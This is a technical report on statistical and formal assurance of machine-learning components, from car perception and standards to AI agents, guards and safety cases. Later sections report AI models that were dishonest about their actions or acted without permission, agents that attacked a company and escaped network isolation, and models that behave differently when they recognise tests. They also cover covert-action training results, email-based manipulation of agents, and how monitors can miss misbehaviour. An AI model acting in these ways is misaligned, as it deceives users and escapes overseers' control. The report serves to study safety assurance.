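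Separating the claims also helps an assessor find those that a distribution shift affects. Suppose the rain sensor misses one rainy approach in 20. In a region where 2% of daylight approaches happen in rain, the car is wrongly under automatic control on 10 of 10,000 approaches. Where 30% happen in rain, this rises to 150. The car is correctly under automatic control on the 7,000 dry approaches, so rainy ones make up 150 of 7,150, or about 2.1%. With the 11 failures in 10,000 permitted for perception and brakes included, the limit in the top claim rises to about one collision in 45 approaches under automatic control, and the camera network plays no part in this increase.

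An assessor must also judge whether the top claim is the right one. This case doesn't limit needless braking, for example, so a car that stopped every few minutes for no reason would satisfy it.

### What the camera figure takes for granted

The perception claim needs four further claims before 3,000 clean approaches can support it. A proof about the controller needs none of them.

The approaches in the test must be representative of those in actual use. Engineers can support this with a sampling plan and with records from ordinary cars that show how often each kind of road, weather and vehicle occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system "randomly" does not sample its operational profile. The claim fails if use includes a condition that the tests missed, such as the mirrored trailer. The condition can also be an administrative rule. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning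 in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with the number of free beds.

The labels must be correct, which for the car means that the second instrument must detect every error of more than 2 metres. Engineers can check it against surveyed distances and measure some approaches with a third instrument. If it detects only a share s of the camera's failures, n approaches with no detected failure support a limit of about 3/(n·s) instead of 3/n. For example, if it misses half the failures, a limit of one in 1,000 becomes one in 500. The claim is weakest when one cause, such as heavy rain, affects both the camera and the second instrument. For training data, developers often have another AI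 system produce the labels, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider such labels high quality.

The test data must not have guided development. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the network on the same 3,000 approaches and releases the one that passes without a failure. A version that truly fails once in 1,000 approaches has a 5% chance of passing. If all 20 versions have this failure rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Similar versions tend to fail on the same approaches, so the real chance may be lower, but the team can no longer claim 95% confidence. To keep 95% confidence across all 20 versions, the team needs about 6,000 approaches without a failure for each. A separate test team and a log of who opened the data are evidence that the test data did not guide development. This requirement is violated if a developer looks at the failures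 and then collects similar training images, or if the same parked van appears in both the training and test data.

Finally, the component and its surroundings must have stayed the same. Engineers can record the exact weights, software and camera model, and compare them with those in each car. A replacement lens, a new processor or a newly popular vehicle can invalidate the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also include effects that build up over time. If the test team restarted the car's computer every morning but a customer's car ran for weeks without a restart, the tests would miss a fault that appears only when the memory is nearly full.

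An assessor who is 95% sure of each of these four claims can be only 80% sure that all four hold, unless there is reason to think the doubts overlap. More test drives of the same kind would not raise that figure.

### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

Dong and colleagues apply the earlier frequency-weighted sum of failure rates to regions of inputs that are far smaller than "rain" or "motorway". They divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. The overall failure probability is then

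λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. They estimate λᵢ by trying many small variations of an input. If a verification tool proves that the network is right throughout a cell, λᵢ is zero. Proofs of local robustness can therefore contribute to a failure rate, but only with the weight that the operational profile gives them.

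They get from λ to a claim about the whole system with a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. If any one of several failures is enough to cause an accident, engineers add their probabilities, as in the table for the braking car. If an accident requires two failures together, engineers need the probability of both, which raises the same problem of shared causes as a guard does. Engineers can also start from a tolerable accident rate and work down the tree to find how reliable the network has to be, then retrain it if it falls short. Dong and colleagues build such a tree for an underwater vehicle that can get too close to a pipeline after misclassifying it. They suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers, but note that there may be little data on how often divers have accidents.

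The first demonstration of the calculation uses artificial data, in which each input is a point in a square and the network sorts points into classes. The square is divided into 62,500 cells. Counting all cells equally gives a failure rate of 0.30%, while weighting them by the profile gives 0.49%. The weighted rate is higher because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

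The second figure may be too low. The network got 1.8% of the separate test points wrong. If those points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, their error rate is also an estimate of λ, and it is almost four times the second figure. Chance may explain some of the gap. The method might also miss failures in cells without any labelled points, because it takes the network's most common answer there as the right one. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell would get a failure rate of zero there. The published upper limit of 0.4899% also looks too low. It matches a calculation that adds 1.96 times the listed variance, although the formula uses the square root of the variance. If the listed number really is a variance, the limit is about 0.88%.

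Images make the profile much harder to estimate. A grid with 250 steps per number has 62,500 cells for two numbers and about 10¹⁹ for eight. Each picture from the underwater vehicle consists of 196,608 numbers, so almost every cell would be empty however many pictures the engineers collected. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each picture into eight numbers, and estimate how often each combination of these occurs. They then draw a sample of pictures, test small variations of each, and average the results, weighted by these estimates.

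This compression makes the calculation possible, but it can remove details that matter. Pictures rebuilt from the eight numbers keep the main object and blur the background. A compressor trained before mirrored trailers existed might encode one as an ordinary lorry or as open road. The method also tests only variations of existing pictures, so it can't measure the failure rate on objects that appear in none of them.

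Developers also usually collect similar numbers of training examples for every class, so the data do not reflect how often each class occurs in use. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge and updating the profile during operation, which requires no labels. They still list learning the profile from sparse data as an unsolved problem in assessing learned components.

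### How much credit to give the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of positions on how much an assurance case may rely on a learned component. At one end is the dependability perspective, in which the case gives the component no credit and safety rests on guards and backups around it. At the other is the trustworthiness perspective, in which the case gives the component credit based on careful training, testing and analysis. They place themselves near the dependability end. Engineers have long faced a similar choice with purchased software whose development they could not inspect.

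If the braking car's assurance case doesn't rely on the camera network, it can replace the perception claim with a claim about a guard, for example that a radar with conventional software never overstates the distance by more than half a metre. The engineers could then retrain the network every night without changing the safety argument, but they would have to accept the guard's needless stops and narrow coverage.

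With full credit, the case keeps the perception claim and must defend all four claims that support it. The credit is also small, since 3,000 approaches without a failure provide only weak assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with failure rates of about 10⁻³, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance with 10⁻⁹. Conservative Bayesian inference could support a stronger claim from the same evidence, but only with justified prior confidence that the network has no faults.

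The disagreement is about whether good development practice justifies more confidence in a perception network than its tests do. Reviewers can trace conventional code to requirements, but they can't do the same with a network's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby consider controlled data and training good practice, but not yet an adequate basis for relying on learned perception. However, guards in city traffic usually need learned perception themselves, so some confidence beyond the test results is unavoidable there, and engineers need a disciplined way to justify it.

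### AMLAS

The best-developed method for earning credit is AMLAS, from the University of York. It divides the work into six stages, each of which ends with a partial argument for the assurance case. For the camera network, they would be:

1. Take the safety requirements for the whole car and decide which of them the network must meet. If a radar without machine learning also measures the distance, the requirement on the network can be weaker.
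2. Translate these into requirements that engineers can measure on images, such as a maximum error in metres, including in low sun or with a dirty lens.
3. Specify and collect the data, and separate them into sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the network and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training, or by formal verification.
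6. Install it in the car and test the complete system.

A failure at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, treat the data as encoding the specification that nobody can write down. They also distinguish safety from general performance. A network can read a road sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so a car on a motorway stops for a sign meant for the exit. Measuring how accurately the network reads signs would not detect that error.

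The argument for the component explicitly assumes that the car's designers gave it the right requirements. The case for the whole car has to justify that assumption. The York group has separate guidance for that, called SACE, which covers the whole system in its environment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists applications to satellite wildfire detection and sepsis treatment.

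A third application, similar to the braking car, is SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its learned part. A radar detects an object, a network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian, and a second network rejects images unlike the training data. The permitted conditions are almost ideal: a straight view of a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. AMLAS still required 34 documents and other items of evidence.

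They identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. They considered needless braking especially hard for a driver to counteract. The requirements for the network include:

- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres;
- at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres;
- at most 0.1% false detections per image;
- at most one miss in 99% of all sequences of five images.

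The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues then checked it in their own system. AMLAS provides a structure for justifying such a figure but doesn't prescribe one.

Their data show how hard it is to satisfy all four claims behind a test result. They used different simulated people in each of the three data sets. The training images show two men and a woman, and the verification images show another woman, a child and a construction worker. This separation strongly protects against test data leaking into development. But the verification data contain only three people, so their 1,848 scenarios give little information about how the network performs on people in general.

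The scenarios also do not follow the frequencies of real traffic. Pedestrians move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second in equal numbers, so someone running is as common as someone walking slowly. This tests the listed speeds evenly but does not give the failure rate on a road. No scenario has a stationary pedestrian, although the operating conditions include one and the system is required to brake for one. An assessor can find such a gap because Borg and colleagues published the whole case. They built SMIRK as a demonstration and stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

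### Warnings from lesser claims

Safety performance indicators can reveal that an assurance case is wrong after the car goes on sale, without waiting for collisions. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the case still holds. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car must not hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim is that it keeps at least 1 metre away from them. If the car often comes closer, something is wrong even if it has hit nobody. If one car breaks the threshold unusually often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case may be at fault.

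The braking car could have an indicator for its distance estimates. After a stop, a parking sensor measures the remaining gap to the obstacle. The car can add the distance it travelled while braking to get the true distance at the start of braking, then compare that with its estimate. The supporting claim might be that the estimate is too long by more than 1 metre on at most one stop in 100.

Such an indicator gives earlier warning because small errors are more common than dangerous ones. By the earlier calculation, detecting that an error rate has doubled takes about a tenth as many cases when the initial rate is one in 100 as when it is one in 1,000. This advantage depends on small and large errors becoming more frequent together. If the network is accurate to within centimetres for everything except mirrored trailers, the indicator gives no warning before the first one appears.

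Engineers also have to decide in advance what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold. Some assurance cases adjust their stated confidence automatically as new measurements arrive. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable for lesser claims, but if doubt spreads to a critical claim, they regard the case itself as deficient.

### What retraining does to the argument

Retraining the camera network removes the evidence for the perception claim in the braking car's assurance case, because the 3,000 clean approaches were made with the old network. The proof about the controller still holds, because it depends only on the 2-metre margin, and the brake specification is unaffected.

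Replaying recorded images through the new network is much faster than driving again. The old recordings can support the claim if they still represent how the car is used and nobody used them to decide what to retrain. The second condition often fails because developers tend to retrain a network after studying its errors. The new network may also make the car brake at different moments, so the camera would record images that differ from the old ones.

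Frequent updates therefore limit the claims that new tests can support. Suppose a company runs 100 test cars that each make 50 approaches a day, and releases a new network every 30 days. Each version can complete at most 150,000 approaches before the next one replaces it. By the rule of three, these support a limit of about one failure in 50,000 approaches. A limit of one in a million would take 600 days of testing without a change to the network. A company that wants both monthly updates and a stricter limit must justify carrying over evidence from earlier versions, or rest more of its case on a guard that doesn't change.

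### What the standards ask for

Certification standards determine how much of this argument a developer has to make. For learned components, several are new or unfinished.

| Document | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including cars | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
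| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions in any industry | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | Still a draft in 2025 |
| NPA 2025-07 | AI in European aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Still a draft in 2025 |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. According to Borg and colleagues, developers test known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely a vehicle is to meet them. This comes close to asking whether the tests represent real use, but the standard leaves each company to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI, including how to specify and check data sets and what to monitor after release.

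UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists topics it must address, but does not prescribe a design. It is most demanding about monitoring, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe its requirements for safety performance indicators as "extensive". This approach suits distribution shift well because each indicator is tied to a particular claim and shows which part of the argument needs new evidence.

TR 5469 discusses distribution shift, calling changes in the inputs "data drift" and changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers "concept drift". As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC intend TS 22440 to turn this material into requirements.

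The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include data sets that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and automatic records of events during operation. The Act does not define how closely the data must match the conditions of use to qualify.

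The proposal provides only a general framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each field of aviation. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still referred to the first proposal as a notice of proposed amendment. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, is meant to supply the matching engineering process for components that finish learning before they enter service.

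## General-purpose models and software agents

Language models, such as those behind chatbots, can answer questions and write code on almost any subject. A software agent lets such a model call tools that can read files, send email or make payments. The braking car does one job on roads that change slowly, but an agent may do many jobs, and nobody can predict how often each will come up.

### Why there is no stable operational profile

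Suppose a company's invoice-handling agent reads incoming email, looks up suppliers and pays bills. Its developers test it on 3,000 past invoices without a failure, which supports an upper limit of one failure per 1,000 invoices at 95% confidence. That limit could become invalid within days, for several unrelated reasons.

The staff may find that the agent handles invoices well and start asking it to settle disputes with suppliers. They can do this without telling the developers, and the tests included no disputes. A provider that sells one model to thousands of companies faces such changes all the time.

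Anyone who can email the company can write part of the agent's input. The tests measured how often the agent fails on ordinary invoices, but a fraudster chooses the wording most likely to make it fail. The failure rate then depends on the fraudster's skill and persistence, which no sample of past invoices can measure.

The agent's earlier actions also create its later inputs. If it saves a wrong bank account number, every later lookup returns that number. Even without such errors, small failure rates add up over a long task. An agent that fails on one step in 1,000 fails at least once in 18% of tasks with 200 independent steps. Developers can count failures per task instead of per step, as the car's engineers counted them per approach, but the result holds only for tasks like those in the tests.

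Finally, providers replace their models, and the new version may be worse. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching its predecessor. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems said the new model was more often dishonest with users about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Clean tests of the earlier model would not have revealed either problem.

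### Conformal prediction when the subject changes

Conformal prediction can still be useful when each question has a short list of possible answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested 16 open-source models on six-option multiple-choice questions. They calibrated each model for 90% coverage on one of 17 subjects and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half.

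Their correction adapts the reweighting method for covariate shift:

1. A separate network turns each question into 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. As in the original method, a classifier estimates the density ratios that serve as weights for the calibration scores.
3. The new question gets a fixed weight λ, normally 1, at an infinite score. The original method would use the new question's own ratio.

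The fixed weight keeps the prediction sets small. Suppose 500 calibration weights add up to 500 and the new question has a ratio of 100. The original method puts 100/600, or about 17%, of the total weight on an infinite score, so a 90% prediction set has to list all six answers. With λ = 1, that share is 0.2%, and the set can be much smaller.

This gain weakens the guarantee. The coverage theorem requires λ to be at least as large as the largest calibration weight. True density ratios average 1 over the old subject, so if the two subjects differ at all, some ratios exceed 1 and the default setting will normally violate this condition. Even with a large enough λ, the guaranteed coverage is reduced by a term that depends on the total variation distance between the old and new scores, which nobody can measure without correct answers from the new subject.

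The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The method raised median coverage for all 16 models, helped most where the standard method did worst, and made the sets only modestly larger. It assumes that a model makes similar errors on questions with similar meanings, whatever the subject. It also needs a sample of questions from the new subject, so it can't prepare the invoice agent for disputes that nobody has raised yet.

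Lin and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work. There is no short list of possible replies to a supplier's complaint, for example, and several replies could be right.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in tests

If a model answers a billion requests a day and does something dangerous once in a million requests, it does so 1,000 times a day. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues try to predict such behaviour from small tests.

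A language model chooses its words at random, so each request has its own probability p of producing a dangerous output. If that output is a fixed sequence of words, developers can calculate p from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word, even if p is too small for the output ever to appear in a test. A request with p = 10⁻⁶ is a near miss, but a test that only counts failures would record it as a success.

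The forecast concerns the worst request, the one with the highest p. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into the score −ln(−ln p) and look only at the highest scores. They plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each score, fit a straight line and extend it beyond the data. If the line is right, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. With invented figures and a factor of one half, the results would be:

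| Number of requests | Highest probability of the dangerous output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | about 3% |
| 1,000,000 | about 18% |

Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. For example, a developer could test 1,000 requests, find none with more than a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, and still forecast serious problems at a million requests.

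The rule of three supports a weaker conclusion from the same 1,000 tests but doesn't require a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line but doesn't guarantee that it stays straight beyond the observed scores. The forecast also depends on future requests coming from the same distribution as the tested ones. If attackers discover a new kind of request, its probabilities may lie far above the line, just as the mirrored trailers were unlike anything in the car's test drives.

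### Models that recognise tests

Language models create another sampling problem, which the camera network does not have. A model may infer that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Exchangeability requires that nothing distinguishes test cases from later ones in advance. Test prompts and real prompts may look the same to a reviewer, but the model may still respond to small differences, such as a company name that sounds invented. If its behaviour depends on those differences, the tests and the real cases are not exchangeable.

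Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, f_T its failure rate when it believes that it is in a test, and f_U its failure rate otherwise. Then

measured failure rate = r · f_T + (1 − r) · f_U.

Suppose f_T is zero, f_U is 1% and the model recognises 90% of tests. The measured failure rate is then 0.1%. If the model mistakes 10% of real cases for tests, its failure rate in use is 0.9%, nine times the measured rate. More tests of the same kind would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

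In September 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. In one experimental training run, the measured rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

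If the model never misbehaved in the tests it recognised and behaved normally in the rest, recognising 20.6% of them would make the measured failure rate about a fifth too low. The real error could be much larger. Suppose only one test in 100 gives the model a reason to deceive, and it recognises exactly those tests. It would then recognise only 1% of all tests, but the measured rate of deception would be zero. Counts based on written reasoning also miss tests that the model recognises without writing that it has.

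Asking models directly whether they are being tested gives another measure. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. The best model reached an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. If the total variation distance between the two groups is d, no sorting method can reach an area above ½ + d − d²/2. An area of 0.83 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.42, so the earlier bound allows the failure rate in use to be 42 percentage points above the tested rate.

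Developers could make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from records of real use. But a recorded session contains responses only to the actions the agent originally took. If a new model tries to open a different file, somebody has to invent the response. Records of ordinary use also contain few of the dangerous situations developers most need to test.

### What verified permissions can prove

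The company can place conventional software between the agent and the bank. This is an assured guard of the kind described earlier for aircraft, and it could allow a payment only if:

- the supplier is on an approved list;
- the payment is at most £5,000;
- the day's payments, including this one, add up to at most £20,000.

Engineers can prove that the agent never pays out more than £20,000 in a day. The day's total starts at zero, and the guard rejects any payment that would take it above the limit, so no sequence of requests can exceed it. The proof holds for any text the model could produce, so it doesn't depend on an operational profile, on whether the model can tell when it is being tested, or on whether the provider later changes the model.

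The guard must check the total and update it in a single operation. Otherwise, if £18,000 has been paid and two requests for £2,000 arrive together, both could pass a check against the old total, and the company would pay £22,000. A few ordinary tests could easily miss this mistake, but an attempt to prove that the limit holds for simultaneous requests would fail and reveal it.

The proof also assumes that the agent has no other route to the bank, which can be hard to ensure. After its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. In September, one of its agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet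 access, has its strongest models search for gaps in the isolation, and monitors all internal use that involves tools.

Even a perfect guard can permit a payment that doesn't serve the company. The agent could pay the same £4,000 bill twice, or pay for goods that never arrived. To prove that such errors can't happen, engineers would need a complete specification of which payments the company should make. Those payments depend on contracts, deliveries and conversations, and specifying them is about as hard as defining which images show a pedestrian.

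Permitted actions can also cause harm when combined. An agent may need to read confidential contracts and email suppliers, but it should not email one supplier's contract to another. A guard could block all outside email once the agent has opened a contract. Engineers can prove that such a rule holds, but the rule would also stop the agent from answering a supplier's question about that supplier's own contract.

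A proved limit and a tested failure rate work well together when harm is measured in money. Suppose the agent is proved to make at most ten payments a day, of at most £2,000 each, and tests show that at most one payment in 1,000 is wrong. The expected loss is then at most £20 a day. After a distribution shift every payment could be wrong, but the loss can't exceed £20,000 a day. No similar limit exists for a leaked contract, because a single email can cause all the harm.

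### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a proved limit on the probability that it doesn't.

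The proof about the braking car already has this form. Its world model contains the stationary obstacle, the brakes and the 2-metre limit on the distance error, and its specification is that the car stops in time. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to far more capable systems and much more detailed world models.

The proof still depends on assumptions about inputs, which are now part of the world model. If the model leaves out mirrored trailers, the proof doesn't cover them. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the world model is adequate, and the verifier proves that the probability of harm within that model is at most one in a billion. The upper limit on the overall probability of harm is still about 5%, unless other evidence limits the probability of harm when the model is wrong.

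Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model need not be exact or complete. It can express uncertainty, for example by allowing a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback if they differ. Writing the assumptions down also lets experts inspect them, whereas many of the assumptions behind test results are left unstated.

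These replies reduce the problem, but each has a drawback. A range wide enough to include icy roads would have required the earlier car to keep about 121 metres from the obstacle instead of 36.8. A monitor detects only events that contradict the model, so it can miss the small copy of the popular van, which produces images that look ordinary. For an agent that deals with people, experts would also have to judge whether a model of human behaviour is adequate, and they have no theory of human behaviour as reliable as the physics of braking.

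Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" because they consider it infeasible at present to understand learned components as well as the proposals require. They rely instead on guards and, for general-purpose AI, on resilience, the ability to detect failures and recover from them. They acknowledge that resilience doesn't directly apply where a failure would be irreversible. Their objection is strongest for open-ended tasks, because engineers can already write an adequate model for narrow ones such as enforcing the payment limit.

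### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to build the tools for this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme originally meant to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical systems such as energy grids. The programme's founders also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers".

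Both plans have changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann judges timely international agreement less likely than before. AI also advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools that let general AI agents write and check proofs. ARIA cancelled a second funding round for physical systems, but existing projects continue to their scheduled end. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple, who started it, became its technical adviser.

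The first applications are in cybersecurity. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that results come faster in information technology and that society has less time to prepare than he had expected. He also pointed to a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which showed a decade ago that formal verification could make software meaningfully more secure. Software is also an easier subject than traffic because engineers can describe a computer far more completely than a road. The move to cybersecurity therefore makes success more likely, but it postpones the hardest test of whether a world model can be good enough for a learned component in a physical environment.

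AI can do the hard work of finding a proof, and a small trusted program can check it, so an error by the AI does little harm. The thesis also recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, safety depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Ammann plans tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that check whether observations still fit the world model. The programme ends in late 2027 and has not yet demonstrated such a guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

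### Safety cases for training

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Developers of general-purpose models find the context the hardest part to state. AI companies have nevertheless begun to adopt the idea, and OpenAI has applied it to training, where the developer controls much more of the environment.

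OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this type of training, not the use of the finished model.

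The documentation has to address three layers of protection:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating. Developers should review the training tasks, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run.
- Containment should keep agents inside an isolated environment that developers attack repeatedly to find gaps. Records of what agents do should be impossible to alter.
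- Monitoring should catch harmful actions as they happen. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI says it should investigate the cause of a serious incident and publish its findings.

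The dissent report and the vetoes should help expose weak assumptions. But the monitoring layer still depends on the statistical claim that it catches a large share of harmful actions ("high recall"). Developers can measure this share only on kinds of misbehaviour they already know. If a monitor caught all 300 recorded incidents, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate at 95% confidence, but only for similar incidents. A more capable model may misbehave in ways that resemble none of the 300.

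thezvi, a blogger who follows AI safety, calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He is wary of arguments that list known risks, and wants developers to treat an attempt at harmful action as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Like the safety performance indicators for cars, a count of attempts should also give earlier warning of a change.

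By 18 November 2026, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. Two weeks later, its leaders proposed common standards requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base these levels partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
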